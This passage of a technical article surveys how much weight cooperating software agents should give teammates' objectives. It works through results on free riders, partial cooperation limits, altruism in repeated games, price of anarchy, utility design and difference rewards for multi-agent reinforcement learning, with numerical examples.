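| 50% | 25% | 4% |
| 75% | 48% | 6% |

Under the ranking norm, average income rose until offers reached 30% of tasks, then fell. Under the discounting norm, agents turned down a larger share of offers as offers became more frequent, and average income kept rising slightly. A designer who had tested only with few offers would have missed this difference.

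Grosz and colleagues also mixed agents that use brownie points with agents that do not. Within a mixed group, the agents that did not use them earned slightly more. But a group of only these agents earned less than a group in which every agent used brownie points. Both results occur because the group divides costs equally. Suppose an offer pays 30 more than the task it displaces, and leaving costs the group 60. In a group of 60 agents, the one that leaves bears 1 of that cost and gains 29 overall, while its colleagues together lose 59. An agent would refuse this offer if k were above 29/59, or about 0.49.

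Even a self-interested agent would refuse to leave if it had to pay the whole 60. Grosz and colleagues expect such a rule to stop almost all departures and significantly lower individual income. SPIRE's agents already lose future tasks or pay when they leave, so adding the full charge could deter them from accepting offers that would benefit the group. Grosz and colleagues advise choosing the settings that work best when everybody uses them. Free riders gained so little in these experiments that a designer would have little incentive to build one.

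Grosz and colleagues found that free riders did slightly better than the responsible agents next to them. They contrast this with Hogg and Jennings' finding that agents with "a moderate amount of social consciousness" do better among selfish partners. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Hogg and Jennings mainly compared balanced agents with selfless ones in the same position. Also, the "moderate" agents in Phoenix were the fully cooperative ones.

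### Cooperation above a minimum

Other experiments use a personal minimum instead of a weight. *Partial Cooperation in Multi-agent Search* (Zivan, Grubshtein and colleagues, 2012) expresses this minimum as a limit on each agent's cost in asymmetric distributed constraint optimisation problems. In these problems, each agent chooses a value, such as a meeting time. Each combination of choices by two connected agents has a cost for each agent, and the two costs can differ. The team's goal is to minimise the total cost.

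In *Partial Cooperation in Multi-agent Local Search*, by Grubshtein, Zivan and Meisels, agents first find a baseline solution by acting selfishly. The paper defines a solution as feasible if no agent's cost exceeds μ + λ, where μ is the agent's baseline cost and λ is the increase it will accept. The experiments use values such as λ = 0.4 with costs of up to 99 per connection, which makes sense only if λ is a fraction of the baseline cost. The limit is then μ(1 + λ), the form that later work uses.

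Suppose two agents can choose between the baseline and three other plans:

| Plan | Agent 1's cost | Agent 2's cost | Total | Smallest λ that allows it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 10 | 20 | 30 | 0 |
| P | 9 | 18 | 27 | 0 |
| Q | 13 | 11 | 24 | 0.3 |
| R | 17 | 2 | 19 | 0.7 |

At λ = 0 neither agent may end up worse off than in the baseline, so they choose P. At λ = 0.4 agent 1 accepts a loss of up to 14, and they choose Q. At λ = 0.8 they choose R, the team's best plan. If agent 1 used a cooperation weight k instead, it would never choose Q. It would prefer P if k is below 1/2 and R if k is above 1/2.

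Under a proportional limit, the agents with the highest baseline costs have to accept the largest increases. At λ = 0.4, agent 1 has to accept 4 more than its baseline cost and agent 2 has to accept 8 more. The selfish baseline therefore affects how much extra cost each agent bears, so a designer should look at how the agents arrived at it.

Zivan and colleagues compared three versions of an exact search method. Total cost fell as λ rose in all three. Agents did best when they could reject a finished solution, almost as well when they ignored outcomes they thought unlikely, and worst when they had to avoid any step that might take them past their limit. Agents can apparently explore more safely when they can veto the final solution.

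For large problems, Grubshtein and colleagues adapted a mechanism that stores the best solution found so far that every agent has approved. It works with any search method, even one that doesn't enforce the limits while searching. They also wrote two algorithms that respect the limits more directly. In Goods-MGM, an agent over its limit tells neighbours which of their current choices it cannot accept. In Asymmetric Gain Coordination (AGC), an agent blocks any change that would push it over its limit, and lets at most one neighbour change at a time.

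The tests compared the two new algorithms with four older ones on networks of 100 agents, using 50 random problems per setting. On random networks with about ten neighbours per agent, the new algorithms found clearly better solutions at both λ = 0.4 and λ = 0.8, while the older ones often reached plans that at least one agent rejected. With five neighbours per agent and λ = 0.8, more plans were acceptable, and MGM2, one of the older algorithms, did best. The search therefore needs to account for agents' limits when they are tight, but perhaps not when they are loose.

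Ze'evi, Zivan and Lev (2018), in *Socially Motivated Partial Cooperation in Multi-agent Local Search*, found a weakness in both new algorithms. As long as nobody was over the limit, each agent pursued its own gain and ignored the harm it did to others. The agents were in effect self-interested (k = 0), except that their neighbours had a veto, so allowing agents to harm each other did not ensure that they did so for the team's benefit.

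To address this, the new algorithms let agents tell each other which choices they prefer. A "taboo" message marks choices that would push the sender over its limit, and a "vote" supports particular choices, with or without exact costs. On random networks, every version with such messages found significantly lower-cost solutions than Goods-MGM and AGC. In meeting scheduling, where the older algorithms did very poorly, the new ones raised attendance by about 4% to 20% from a baseline near 75%. On graph colouring, the older algorithms remained competitive.

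More detailed messages did not always help. Yes-or-no votes gave the best meeting schedules, and agents that sent exact costs along with taboos did much worse. Ze'evi and colleagues suggest that missing a meeting is about equally bad for every agent, so the exact costs added only noise.

The limit can also move. Suppose an agent has a baseline cost of 10 and λ = 0.4, and its cost then falls to 6. If the limit stays at 14, the agent is willing to give up all of that gain and more. An agent that wants to keep its gains lowers its baseline to 6, which lowers its limit to 8.4. A reciprocating agent does this only when its own action brought the gain, and keeps the limit at 14 when a neighbour's action did. On random networks, agents with fixed limits found the best solutions. In meeting scheduling, reciprocating agents beat those that always kept their gains, and with some kinds of message they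 also beat agents with fixed limits. Agents with fixed limits revealed far more about their preferences, which matters if the agents belong to different owners.

Eisen, Mor and Zivan (2014) point out in *Subjective Partial Cooperation in Multi-agent Local Search* that the basic model treats all partners alike. But an agent may accept a larger loss for a long-standing partner than for a stranger.

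### When a little coordination is worse than none

How much agents coordinate is a separate setting from how much weight they give each other's objectives. In *Towards an Understanding of the Value of Cooperation in uncertain world*, Wang, Sycara and Scerri (2011) gave agents a simple shared task that each could also work on effectively alone. They varied how much the agents shared information and allocated resources together, and how uncertain the environment was. Coordination usually helped, but sometimes a team did better with no coordination than with a little, even when communication was free. Whether a little coordination helped depended on how uncertain the environment was and what the agents understood about it at the start.

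This can happen in the delivery team when a message goes unread. A report from agent 1 lowers the expected loss from 1 to 0.83 if both agents adjust to it. But if agent 1 reports and cuts its own delivery from a half to a third of x1, and agent 2 never reads the message, the loss is 1.06. Both agents care fully about the team, and a lower k would not help them. They need confirmation that the message arrived, or a rule to keep the old plan until it does.

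### A test procedure

A designer can combine these experiments into one test of a finished decision rule:

1. **Vary the weight.** Try k = 0, 1/2, 1 and 2, a selfless agent, and a minimum if an owner requires one. Run each with the agents' ordinary estimates and again with the others' true gains.
2. **Vary scarcity.** Change the resources per agent, the time to decide, and the number of colleagues free to take over a task.
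3. **Vary the outside offers.** Include some that the team should want its members to accept and some that it should not. Run the test both with and without a known end date.
4. **Vary the partners.** In a team of six, use zero, one, three and five selfish agents, and move them between positions.
5. **Reuse the same random scenarios in every setting.** If the difference between two weights varies from scenario to scenario with a standard deviation of 100, then 12 scenarios give a standard error of 29 and 48 give 14. A true gap of 30 would be lost in the noise with 12.
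6. **Record welfare and who pays.** Add up the original utilities, without brownie points or weighted gains. Then list the average result for each kind of agent, the worst individual result, the tasks left undone, and the good offers refused.

The runs with true gains help to show why welfare peaks below k = 1. If it peaks at k = 1 with true gains but at a lower weight with ordinary estimates, the estimates need improving. If it peaks below 1 even with true gains, the agents are probably failing to coordinate.

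If total welfare rises with k but the cooperative agents become poorer than their selfish partners, the team needs to divide its costs differently. The weight is helping the team, but owners will be tempted to lower it. The designer can compensate the agents that help or charge departing agents for the harm they cause. Someone must first decide whether the selfish partners' gains count toward the total. If the partners are outsiders, their gains don't count, so a loan that costs a member 8 and saves an outsider 20 lowers the total by 8.

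## Check what happens when every agent uses the same weight

If one agent raises its weight towards k = 1 while the others keep their policies, and it knows what everyone gains, team welfare cannot fall. But if a designer raises the weight for the whole team, all the agents change their behavior, and the team may settle into a worse equilibrium than before, even with no uncertainty about anyone's gains.

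### Threats that caring agents will not carry out

Bernheim and Stark (1988) argue in *Altruism within the Family Reconsidered* that altruists have trouble enforcing agreements because they are reluctant to punish a partner who breaks them. They show this in a repeated game, and a simple exchange of favours illustrates the mechanism.

In every round, each of two agents can do the other a small favour and a large one. The small favour lowers the giver's payoff by 1 and raises the receiver's by 9. The large favour lowers the giver's payoff by 4 and raises the receiver's by 5. After each round there is a 40% chance of another, so the expected number of further rounds is two thirds. If both agents do both favours, each gains 14 and loses 5, so the team gets 18 per round.

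At k = 0 the agents can enforce this by agreeing that all favours stop for good once anyone withholds one. An agent that withholds both favours saves 5 now but loses an expected 9 × 2/3 = 6 later, so it cooperates. The threat is credible because a self-interested agent has no reason to resume favours alone once they have stopped.

At k = 1/2, an agent values the small favour at 4.5 and gives up only 1 to do it, so it would do that favour whatever had happened before. Its partner therefore risks losing only the large favours if it withholds one. Withholding a large favour leaves the partner 4 better off and the other agent 5 worse off, a net gain of 1.5 at this weight. If both then stop doing large favours, each is worse off by 1 per round. The partner counts that as a loss of 1.5 per round, or 1 over the expected future. This is less than the gain, so it withholds the favour and the team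 drops to 16.

| Weight used by both agents | Small favours | Large favours | Team welfare per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| k below 1/9 | under threat | under threat | 18 |
| k from 1/9 to 0.59 | always | never | 16 |
| k from 0.59 to 0.8 | always | under threat | 18 |
| k above 0.8 | always | always | 18 |

The 18 in the top row depends on the agents trusting each other from the start. Self-interested agents who never begin to cooperate get nothing, while agents at k = 1/2 do the small favours without any threat. So a designer who can't be sure the agents will find the good equilibrium might still prefer k = 1/2 to k = 0.

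Bernheim and Stark also prove that the outcome of a repeated game comes arbitrarily close to the efficient one as altruism becomes perfect. They consider only one kind of punishment, a return to what the players would do in a single round. Povey (2012), in *The Socially Optimal Level of Altruism*, allows harsher ones. His players take turns having a chance to harm someone, like islanders who each finish a bottle of beer and either walk to the bin or throw the bottle into a neighbour's garden. Throwing it saves a walk of varying length and lowers the neighbour's payoff by 1. The players can punish a thrower by throwing later bottles into his garden.

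A higher weight makes people less tempted to throw bottles, but also less willing to punish and harder to punish. If a bottle lands in my garden instead of a neighbour's, I lose 1 and the neighbour is spared 1, so with weight k I mind by only 1 − k. In Povey's model, players can never sustain the fully efficient outcome at weights just below 1, although they can at lower weights if they are patient enough, and at k = 1 nobody wants to do harm.

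Hwang and Bowles (2012), in *Is altruism bad for cooperation?*, find a similar effect without repetition. Members of a group contribute effort to a common project and then may punish each other, and their dislike of free riders gives them a motive to do so. Suppose ten members can each contribute between 0 and 1, every unit brings each member 0.2, and contributing e costs e²/2. With the strength of the dislike set at 0.5, Hwang and Bowles' equations give:

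| Altruism a | Contribution per member | Payoff per member |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| 0.3 | 0.20 | 0.38 |
| close to 1 | about 0.38 | about 0.68 |

Up to a = 0.3, members contribute just enough to escape punishment, and more altruistic colleagues tolerate less effort from them. Above 0.3, members' concern for each other makes them contribute more, but their contributions never return to 0.5.

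Hwang and Bowles divide a by the number of other members, so a = 1 in a group of ten gives each colleague a weight of only 1/9, not counting the part that depends on the colleague's conduct. Their altruism scale therefore stops far short of full cooperation. If k = 1 and no one wished to punish anyone, each member would contribute the full unit and receive 1.5.

A system of software agents can apply penalties automatically, so it doesn't matter if the agents are reluctant to punish each other. The SPIRE simulator did this by giving unreliable agents less valuable tasks. The designer should still check how much the penalty hurts an agent at the chosen weight, since a fine paid to colleagues has no effect at k = 1.

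Unequal weights cause another problem, which Povey describes using a three-stage game from Bernheim and Stark. Agent A cares somewhat about B, and B cares only about itself. A spends some of its resources, B spends some of its own, and then A divides what it has left between itself and B. B overspends because it knows A will help it later. A foresees this and overspends at the start, so that B has less to count on. This can get worse if A cares more about B. If a helpful agent controls a shared reserve, the designer can limit overspending by fixing the transfers before anyone spends.

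### Congestion and shared costs

The price of anarchy compares a team's worst equilibrium with its best possible outcome. When agents share costs or delays, it is the total cost in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total, so a ratio of 1 means that even the worst equilibrium is optimal. The price of stability uses the best equilibrium instead.

In a linear congestion game, each agent chooses a set of links, and the delay on a link rises linearly with the number of agents using it. Chen and colleagues restate a 2010 result by Caragiannis and co-authors. If every agent uses the same weight k, the price of anarchy is (5 + 4k)/(2 + k), which rises with k. In symmetric load balancing, where all agents have the same options and each picks a single link, the price of anarchy is 4/(3 + k), which falls as k rises.

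| Weight | Congestion games: worst equilibrium | Congestion games: upper limit for the best equilibrium, 2/(1 + k) | Symmetric load balancing: worst equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| k = 0 | 2.5 | 2 | 1.33 |
| k = 1/2 | 2.8 | 1.33 | 1.14 |
| k = 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

A network with three agents reproduces the figure of 3. Each agent can take a direct route over its own lane and its own bridge, or a detour over the next agent's lane and both of the other agents' bridges. The delay on a lane equals the number of agents on it, and the delay on a bridge is twice the number of agents on it.

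If all three agents go direct, each has a delay of 1 + 2 = 3, for a total of 9. If all three take the detour, every lane carries one agent and every bridge carries two, so each agent has a delay of 1 + 4 + 4 = 9, for a total of 27.

Suppose one agent leaves the detour for its direct route. It then shares its lane with one other agent and its bridge with two, so its own delay falls from 9 to 8. Delay rises by 1 for the agent already in that lane and by 2 for each of the two already on that bridge. The bridges the switching agent left become faster, which reduces the other agents' total delay by 4. Overall, the switch increases the others' total delay by 1, the same amount by which it reduces the agent's own.

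At any k below 1, the agent switches, the other two then have reason to follow, and the total drops to 9. At k = 1, the agent sees no benefit in switching, so it stays, and so do the other two. If the delay on a bridge is (1 + k) times the number of agents on it, agents with weight k get stuck in the same way, and the ratio of the two totals is exactly (5 + 4k)/(2 + k).

For load balancing, consider two agents and two links, where each agent gives weight k to the other's delay. The delay on link 1 equals the number of agents on it, and the delay on link 2 is always 2 + k. With both agents on link 1, the total delay is 4. If one moves to link 2, its own delay rises by k and the other's falls by 1, so it has no reason to move, although the total would be 3 + k. Agents with a higher k will accept a slower link to reduce another agent's delay, so they can get stuck only when the possible improvement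 is small.

The two results differ because improving a bad outcome takes one move in symmetric load balancing but several in the three-agent network. In load balancing, one agent can always improve a bad allocation by moving from a crowded link to a less crowded one, and it makes more such moves the more it cares about the others. In the three-agent network, the first move hurts the others. A selfish agent ignores that harm and makes the move, but a caring agent refuses, much as neither agent would lift the crate alone.

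The price of anarchy measures the worst network for each weight, so the table doesn't show that a typical team does worse at k = 1. Under full cooperation (k = 1), the best joint outcome is always an equilibrium, so if the designer can tell the agents to start there, they will stay there. Letting two agents switch together also helps. In the three-agent network, this cuts the total from 27 to 21, and the third agent then switches too.

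Agents that care about each other can get stuck with an even worse outcome when they share a fixed cost. Two agents split the rent of a warehouse that costs 100, when one that costs 10 would serve them just as well. At k = 0, each agent pays 50, so one moves to the cheaper warehouse and the other follows. At k = 1, neither moves alone, because the team would then pay 110 instead of 100. For games of this kind with n agents, Chen and colleagues find a price of anarchy of n/(1 − k), which grows without limit as k approaches 1.

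Mixed weights may weaken the guarantee further. For linear congestion games with weights from 0 to 1, Chen and colleagues can prove only that the worst equilibrium is at most 7 times as bad as the optimum, compared with 3 times when everyone uses k = 1. In symmetric load balancing, the limit is 1.2 when half the team is fully cooperative and half is self-interested, slightly worse than the 1.14 when everyone uses k = 1/2. The good results for load balancing also require each agent to settle on one link. If agents choose their links at random, the worst equilibrium can be nearly twice as bad as the optimum at any weight.

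### When no weight helps

In some problems, agents can get stuck on a suboptimal plan whatever weight they all use. Suppose agent 1 can cover task X or task Y, each worth 10 to the team, and agent 2 can cover X or a worthless task Z. A task's value counts only once, even if both agents cover it. In the best plan, agent 1 covers Y and agent 2 covers X, for a total of 20.

If agent 1 is on X and agent 2 on Z, the total is 10. Agent 2 adds nothing by joining agent 1 on X, and agent 1 adds nothing by moving to Y, because X would then go uncovered. Two fully cooperative agents can therefore stay at half the best total.

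Lowering k does not always help. If agent 1 always earns 10 for whichever task it covers, and agent 2 earns 10 only for covering X alone, neither gains by moving at any k from 0 to 1. Chen and colleagues use this example to show that altruism does not improve the guarantee of one half that Adrian Vetta proved in 2002 for self-interested agents. That guarantee applies to a large class of games in which an extra agent adds less the more the others already cover, and each agent earns at least what it adds. In these games, the guarantee stays at one half for every mixture of weights between 0 and 1.

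The designer can get past this limit by changing the agents' objectives. In *Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation -- Part II* (2018), an agent receives a fraction f(j) of a task's value, where j is the number of agents covering that task. A fully cooperative agent behaves as if f(1) = 1 and f(j) = 0 for every j above 1, because a second agent on a task adds nothing. Difference rewards for learning agents also credit each agent only with what it adds.

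Now let f(2) = 0.418. Agent 2 leaves Z for X, where it earns 4.18 instead of nothing. Agent 1's credit on X falls from 10 to 4.18, so agent 1 moves to Y and earns 10 again. The team reaches 20, although neither agent gives the other's objective more weight than before.

The number 0.418 comes from a rule that Martin Gairing published in 2009. Starting from f(1) = 1, it sets

f(j + 1) = j × f(j) − 1/(e − 1)

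where e is about 2.718, so that 1/(e − 1) is about 0.582. The next credit is 2 × 0.418 − 0.582 = 0.254. With these credits, every equilibrium covers at least 1 − 1/e of the best possible value, or about 63%, for any number of agents. Splitting a task's value equally looks more natural, but its guarantee falls from 2/3 with two agents towards 1/2 in large teams.

Paccagnan, Chandan and Marden (2018), in *Utility Design for Distributed Resource Allocation -- Part I*, extend this approach beyond coverage. They compute the exact worst-case ratio for a given set of credits and find the best credits with an efficiently solvable linear program. The guarantee holds for any learning method that brings the agents to an equilibrium. Their ratio divides the achieved value by the best possible value, so it lies between 0 and 1 and higher is better, unlike the ratios for delays, which are at least 1 and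 better when lower.

Agents with partial information can use such credits, because each needs to know only the values of the tasks it has chosen and how many agents cover them. According to *Distributed control and game design* (2019), the designer should also be able to set the credits without knowing the tasks, their values or the agents' options. This makes the rule robust, but it also prevents the designer from adjusting the rule to perform better on an easy problem.

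The new credits can also spoil a good outcome. Suppose agent 2 can cover only task X, worth 10, and agent 1 can cover either X or task Y, worth 4. The best total is 14. Fully cooperative agents reach it, because agent 1 adds 4 by covering Y and nothing by covering X. With f(2) = 0.418, agent 1 gets 4.18 for joining agent 2 on X but only 4 for covering Y, so it chooses X and the team gets only 10. This is the only equilibrium, so a better starting point would not help.

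A designer who can assign good starting tasks, or let pairs of agents change tasks together, should therefore keep the fully cooperative objective. The redesigned credits suit teams whose agents adapt one at a time from arbitrary starting tasks. In either case, the designer should judge the result by the value of the tasks covered, not by the credits.

### The smallest weight that removes a dilemma

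In other situations a weight k below 1 is enough. Consider a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Cooperating is better against a cooperator when 3 + 3k exceeds 5, so k must be above 2/3, and better against a defector when 5k exceeds 1 + k, so k must be above only 1/4.

| Weight used by both players | Equilibrium | Total payoff |
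|---|---|---|
| k below 1/4 | both defect | 2 |
| k from 1/4 to 2/3 | one cooperates, the other defects | 5 |
| k above 2/3 | both cooperate | 6 |

In the middle range, the players must agree on who will defect. If both defect because each expects the other to cooperate, they get only 2. The designer can reach the upper threshold by having each player give away 40% of its reward, because a lone defector then keeps 3 of its 5, no more than it would have by cooperating. Giving away 40% corresponds to a weight of 0.4/0.6 = 2/3.

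Apt and Schäfer's *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* measures how much concern a game needs in this sense. The selfishness level is the smallest α for which adding α times team welfare to every player's payoff makes a best joint outcome an equilibrium. For each profitable deviation from that outcome, the designer divides the deviator's gain by the group's loss. The largest ratio is the level for that outcome, and if several outcomes are best, the designer uses the lowest of their levels. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a defector gains 2 and total payoff falls by 1, so α = 2, which again gives k = 2/3.

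The selfishness level can be infinite. If two players compete for a fixed prize and the loser can always win by changing its action, no α produces an equilibrium, because the total payoff never changes. The level can also be zero in a game with a bad equilibrium. In the coverage example, the plan worth 20 is already an equilibrium, but the agents may stay at the one worth 10. Apt and Schäfer show that the selfishness level is unrelated to the price of anarchy and the price of stability, so a designer has to calculate separately whether the best outcome is stable and how bad the other equilibria are.

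Willis and colleagues (2023) use a stricter standard, counting a dilemma as resolved only when every agent prefers to cooperate. They measure the smallest share of its reward that each agent must give away for that to happen. They find that dilemmas that look alike can differ greatly as the group grows. In some, the right pattern of transfers keeps the difficulty from rising with the number of agents, while in others the agents have to share almost all of their rewards.

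A public goods game shows why the share alone can mislead. Each of n agents can pay 1 into a fund that doubles the money and divides it equally. An agent that keeps a share s of its reward gains 2/n − s by paying in, so it contributes when s is below 2/n. Four agents can each keep up to half of their rewards and still contribute, but a hundred can keep only up to 2%. The required weight k on each other agent's reward, relative to the agent's own, rises much less, from 1/3 to just under 1/2.

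In 2025, Willis and colleagues extended the measure to games that last many steps, in which agents learn their policies. They define the self-interest level as the largest share of their own rewards that agents can keep while still resolving the dilemma. In a dilemma as they define it, cooperating always increases the total reward, so equal sharing always resolves it and the level is never below 1/n. The coverage trap and the overpriced warehouse don't meet this definition, because the first agent to move doesn't increase the total.

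More complicated games can have several thresholds, as in one of their examples, where the first part of each agent's contribution earns more than the rest. Suppose four agents share a fund that triples the first half of each agent's money and doubles the second half. An agent that keeps more than 3/4 of its reward contributes nothing, one that keeps between 1/2 and 3/4 contributes half, and one that keeps less than 1/2 contributes everything. The thresholds of 3/4 and 1/2 correspond to weights of 1/9 and 1/3.

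Willis and colleagues estimate the level for learned games by training agents at different settings. They applied the method to three environments from Melting Pot, a suite of multi-agent test games, and found that exchanging rewards can move agents from a selfish equilibrium to a collective one. The estimate depends on the training as well as the game, because agents that fail to cooperate at some setting may lack the incentive or may not have discovered how. Training again from policies that already cooperate can help distinguish these cases, because agents with enough incentive should keep cooperating.

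### Concern for only part of the team

So far each agent has given all its colleagues equal weight. Agents that care only about their own subgroup can do more harm than purely self-interested agents. Suppose A can take an action that lowers its own payoff by 1, raises its partner B's by 5 and lowers an outsider C's by 10. If A is self-interested, it refuses. If A gives B full weight and C none, it acts because it sees a net gain of 4, but the team as a whole loses 6. If A gives C full weight too, it refuses.

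Subgroups can do harm without intending any. Chen and colleagues cite work by Hayrapetyan and co-authors on coalitions in congested networks, in which each coalition minimises its members' combined delay. The resulting equilibria can have a higher total delay than those without coalitions. Beaudry, Cahuc and Kempf made the general question the title of a paper in 2000, *Is It Harmful to Allow Partial Cooperation?*

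Povey gives an example from wage bargaining, based on work by Calmfors and Driffill. A union that bargains for a whole industry can push wages up further than one that bargains with a single firm, because customers cannot switch to a cheaper competitor in the same industry. This can raise unemployment. A union that bargains for the whole economy asks for less than an industry union, because it knows that raising all wages mainly raises prices. Povey concludes that if people cannot learn to care about everyone, complete selfishness may be better than selective altruism.

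A designer who introduces cooperation gradually should therefore consider whom each step leaves out. If every weight in the example rises from 0 to 1/2, A values acting at −1 + 2.5 − 5 = −3.5 and still refuses to act. If A gives B full weight before giving C any, A acts and lowers the team's total by 6. If A cannot observe C, the designer can subtract an estimate of the harm to C from A's value for acting, and any estimate above 4 would stop A.

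## Give learning agents a reward they can learn from

The agents so far could work out what their actions were worth, or estimate it from what colleagues told them. A reinforcement learning agent has to find out by trial and error, becoming more likely to repeat actions that led to higher rewards. If every agent receives the team's reward, each one learns at k = 1, which is the right aim for a team. But that reward depends on what every agent did, so an agent can't easily tell how much its own action contributed. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

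### How other agents hide an action's effect

A team of 100 agents might receive the sum of its members' contributions as its reward. If each contribution varies at random with a variance of 1, the team's reward has a variance of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. If one agent has an action worth 0.5 more than the alternative, its signal-to-noise ratio is 0.5/10 = 0.05. The agent would have to try each action about 3,200 times to measure the difference with a standard error of 0.25. If it saw only its own contribution, the ratio would be 0.5, and 32 tries of each action would be enough.

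Rewarding each agent only for its own contribution works here because the contributions add up, but it fails when they overlap. *Multi-Agent Reward Analysis for Learning in Noisy Domains* (Agogino and Tumer, 2005) simulates 30 rovers that observe points of interest. Only the closest rover's observation of a point counts, and the team receives the point's value divided by that rover's squared distance. Suppose one rover is already 5 units from a point worth 10. A second rover that moves equally close would receive a reward of 10/25 = 0.4 if it were rewarded as though it were alone, but it would add nothing for the team. It would help the team more by going to an unvisited point worth 3, where it would add about 0.12.

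### The difference reward

Wolpert and Tumer, in *Optimal Payoff Functions for Members of Collectives*, study rewards that keep the team's aim but are easier to learn from. The difference reward compares the team's result with what it would have been if the agent had taken a default action:

D_i = G(a_i, a_−i) − G(c_i, a_−i)

Here G is the team's reward, a_i is the agent's action, a_−i stands for everyone else's actions, and c_i is the default, which can mean doing nothing or being absent. If the agent switches from action a to action b while the others' actions stay the same, the second term does not change. It cancels when we compare the two actions:

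D_i(a) − D_i(b) = G(a, a_−i) − G(b, a_−i)

The difference reward therefore ranks the agent's actions in the same order as the team's reward, so it also corresponds to k = 1. In the team of 100, the other 99 contributions appear in both terms and cancel. If the default is to contribute nothing, the agent's reward is its own contribution, with a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.5. The second rover gets 0 for joining the first and about 0.12 for visiting the new point.

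Agogino and Tumer measure these two properties separately. "Factoredness" is how often a change in one agent's state moves that agent's reward and the team's reward in the same direction. "Learnability" is how much the agent's reward depends on that agent compared with how much it depends on the others.

| Reward for one rover | Same ranking as the team's reward? | Noise from the others |
|---|---|---|
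| The team's full reward | always | all of it |
| What it would earn if alone | often not | none |
| Difference reward | always | usually much less |

According to *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, a designer cannot in general make every agent's reward perfect in both respects. When the agents' actions interact, some noise from the other agents usually has to remain in an agent's reward.

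Difference rewards don't change the ranking, so they don't change the equilibria. Two agents stuck in the coverage example will stay stuck unless the designer redesigns their credits or gives them better starting tasks.

### What the comparison requires

Someone has to estimate what would have happened if the agent had taken a default action instead, and the designer has to choose that action. With a simulator, the estimate takes an extra run for each agent, so a team of 30 needs 31 runs instead of the one needed to compute the team's reward.

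When a problem lasts several steps, the designer should compare the whole episode with one in which the agent did nothing from the start. For example, a robot can knock over a bucket in the first step and mop up in the second. Mopping lowers the team's reward by 1, and leaving the spill lowers it by 10. If the designer compares each step separately with doing nothing, the robot gets −1 − (−10) = 9 for mopping up its own spill and 0 for leaving the bucket alone, so it learns to knock over buckets. If the designer compares whole episodes, the robot gets −1 for the spill and the mopping together.

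Partial observation causes a different error. A rover needs the positions of all the others to compute its difference reward. Agogino and Tumer point out that this can be harder than using the team's reward, which one computer can calculate and broadcast to everyone. If the rover counts only the rovers it can see, it may get credit for a point that a hidden rover already covers, and if it sees none, it computes its reward as if it were alone.

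Suppose a rover can't see a second rover, which is at the point worth 10 in 80% of cases. The first rover's true difference reward for going there is 0 in those cases and 0.4 in the rest, or 0.08 on average, so it should prefer the other point, which gives 0.12. It learns this if a central simulator calculates the reward during training, even though it never sees the second rover. If it calculates the reward from its own view, it expects 0.4 and chooses the wrong point.

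The partial-view difference reward may still be worth using despite the error. In Agogino and Tumer's analysis of a fixed environment, it was much better aligned with the team's reward than the reward for acting alone was. It was also easier to learn from than the full difference reward, especially when a rover had many others nearby.

When only the team's reward is available, an agent can try to filter out the other agents' effect on that reward. *All learning is local*, by Chang, Ho and Kaelbling, models the world from one agent's limited perspective as a linear system. The agent then constructs its own training signal with a Kalman filter, which estimates a changing hidden quantity from noisy readings.

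### Counterfactual critics

Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, brought the difference reward to deep learning with a method called COMA. During training, a neural network called a critic estimates Q, the team's total future reward, from the state and everybody's actions. COMA compares the action that an agent took with the average over all the actions it might have taken:

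A_i = Q(s, a_i, a_−i) − Σ_b π_i(b) Q(s, b, a_−i)

where π_i(b) is the probability that the agent would choose action b, given what it has observed. The designer needs neither a default action nor extra simulations. The critic also judges knocking over the bucket by everything that follows, so the robot gets no credit for creating the spill.

In the crate example, where two agents can each lift the crate or leave it on the floor, the reward is minus the loss. If agent 2 lifts, the reward is 0 when agent 1 lifts too and −5 when it doesn't. If agent 1 lifts 60% of the time, the average reward is −2. Relative to that average, lifting scores +2 and leaving the crate scores −3, so training makes agent 1 more likely to lift.

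Subtracting the average reduces noise without changing the expected direction of training. The average is the same whichever action the agent took, and the action probabilities must add up to 1, so the average's expected effects on those probabilities cancel. Foerster and colleagues use this to prove that, under standard assumptions, COMA converges to a locally optimal policy, which may not be the best one. For example, if both agents start out lifting less than one time in six, each does better by leaving its end down, and training pushes both towards never lifting.

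Foerster and colleagues tested COMA on battles in the video game StarCraft. Each agent controlled one unit and saw only as far as the firing range. All agents received the same reward for damage, kills and victories. The researchers trained each method 35 times and measured the percentage of battles won.

| Team | Hand-written rule | Better of two independent learners | Central critic, ordinary baseline | COMA |
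|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines | 35 | 56 | 83 | 87 |
| 5 marines | 66 | 63 | 71 | 81 |
| 5 wraiths | 70 | 57 | 76 | 82 |
| 2 dragoons, 3 zealots | 63 | 27 | 39 | 47 |

The last two columns show the effect of the counterfactual comparison, which added 4 to 10 percentage points. In three of the four scenarios, using a central critic at all made a bigger difference. The teams had only three to five agents, so there was less noise to remove than in a team of 100. In the last scenario, the hand-written rule beat COMA's average, and COMA's best run won only 65% of its games. Foerster and colleagues expect larger teams to be more difficult, because the critic is harder to train and exploration is harder to coordinate.

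### Mixing individual and team rewards

Another way to strengthen the signal is to reward agents partly for their own results. *Balancing Rational and Other-Regarding Preferences in Cooperative-Competitive Environments* (2021) describes training on a mixture of "selfish" and "social" rewards as the simplest way to balance the two. If the social reward is the sum of all the agents' rewards and the two weights add up to 1, the weight on the social reward is k.

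A lower k reduces the noise, but it also changes what the agent learns. Suppose an action raises the reward of one of the 100 agents by 0.5 and lowers the others' total reward by 0.6. Each agent's own reward again has a variance of 1.

| Training reward | Average effect of the action | Standard deviation of the noise | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward (k = 0) | +0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
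| k = 1/2 | +0.2 | 5.1 | 0.04 |
| Team reward (k = 1) | −0.1 | 10 | −0.01 |
| Difference reward | −0.1 | 1 | −0.1 |

The agent at k = 0 gets the clearest signal, but it learns to take an action that harms the team. The difference reward makes this harm ten times easier to detect than the team's reward does, without changing the agent's objective. When a mixture improves a team's results, we need to know whether it changed the agents' objectives or helped them learn something they could have aimed for anyway.

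#### Preferred ways of doing the task

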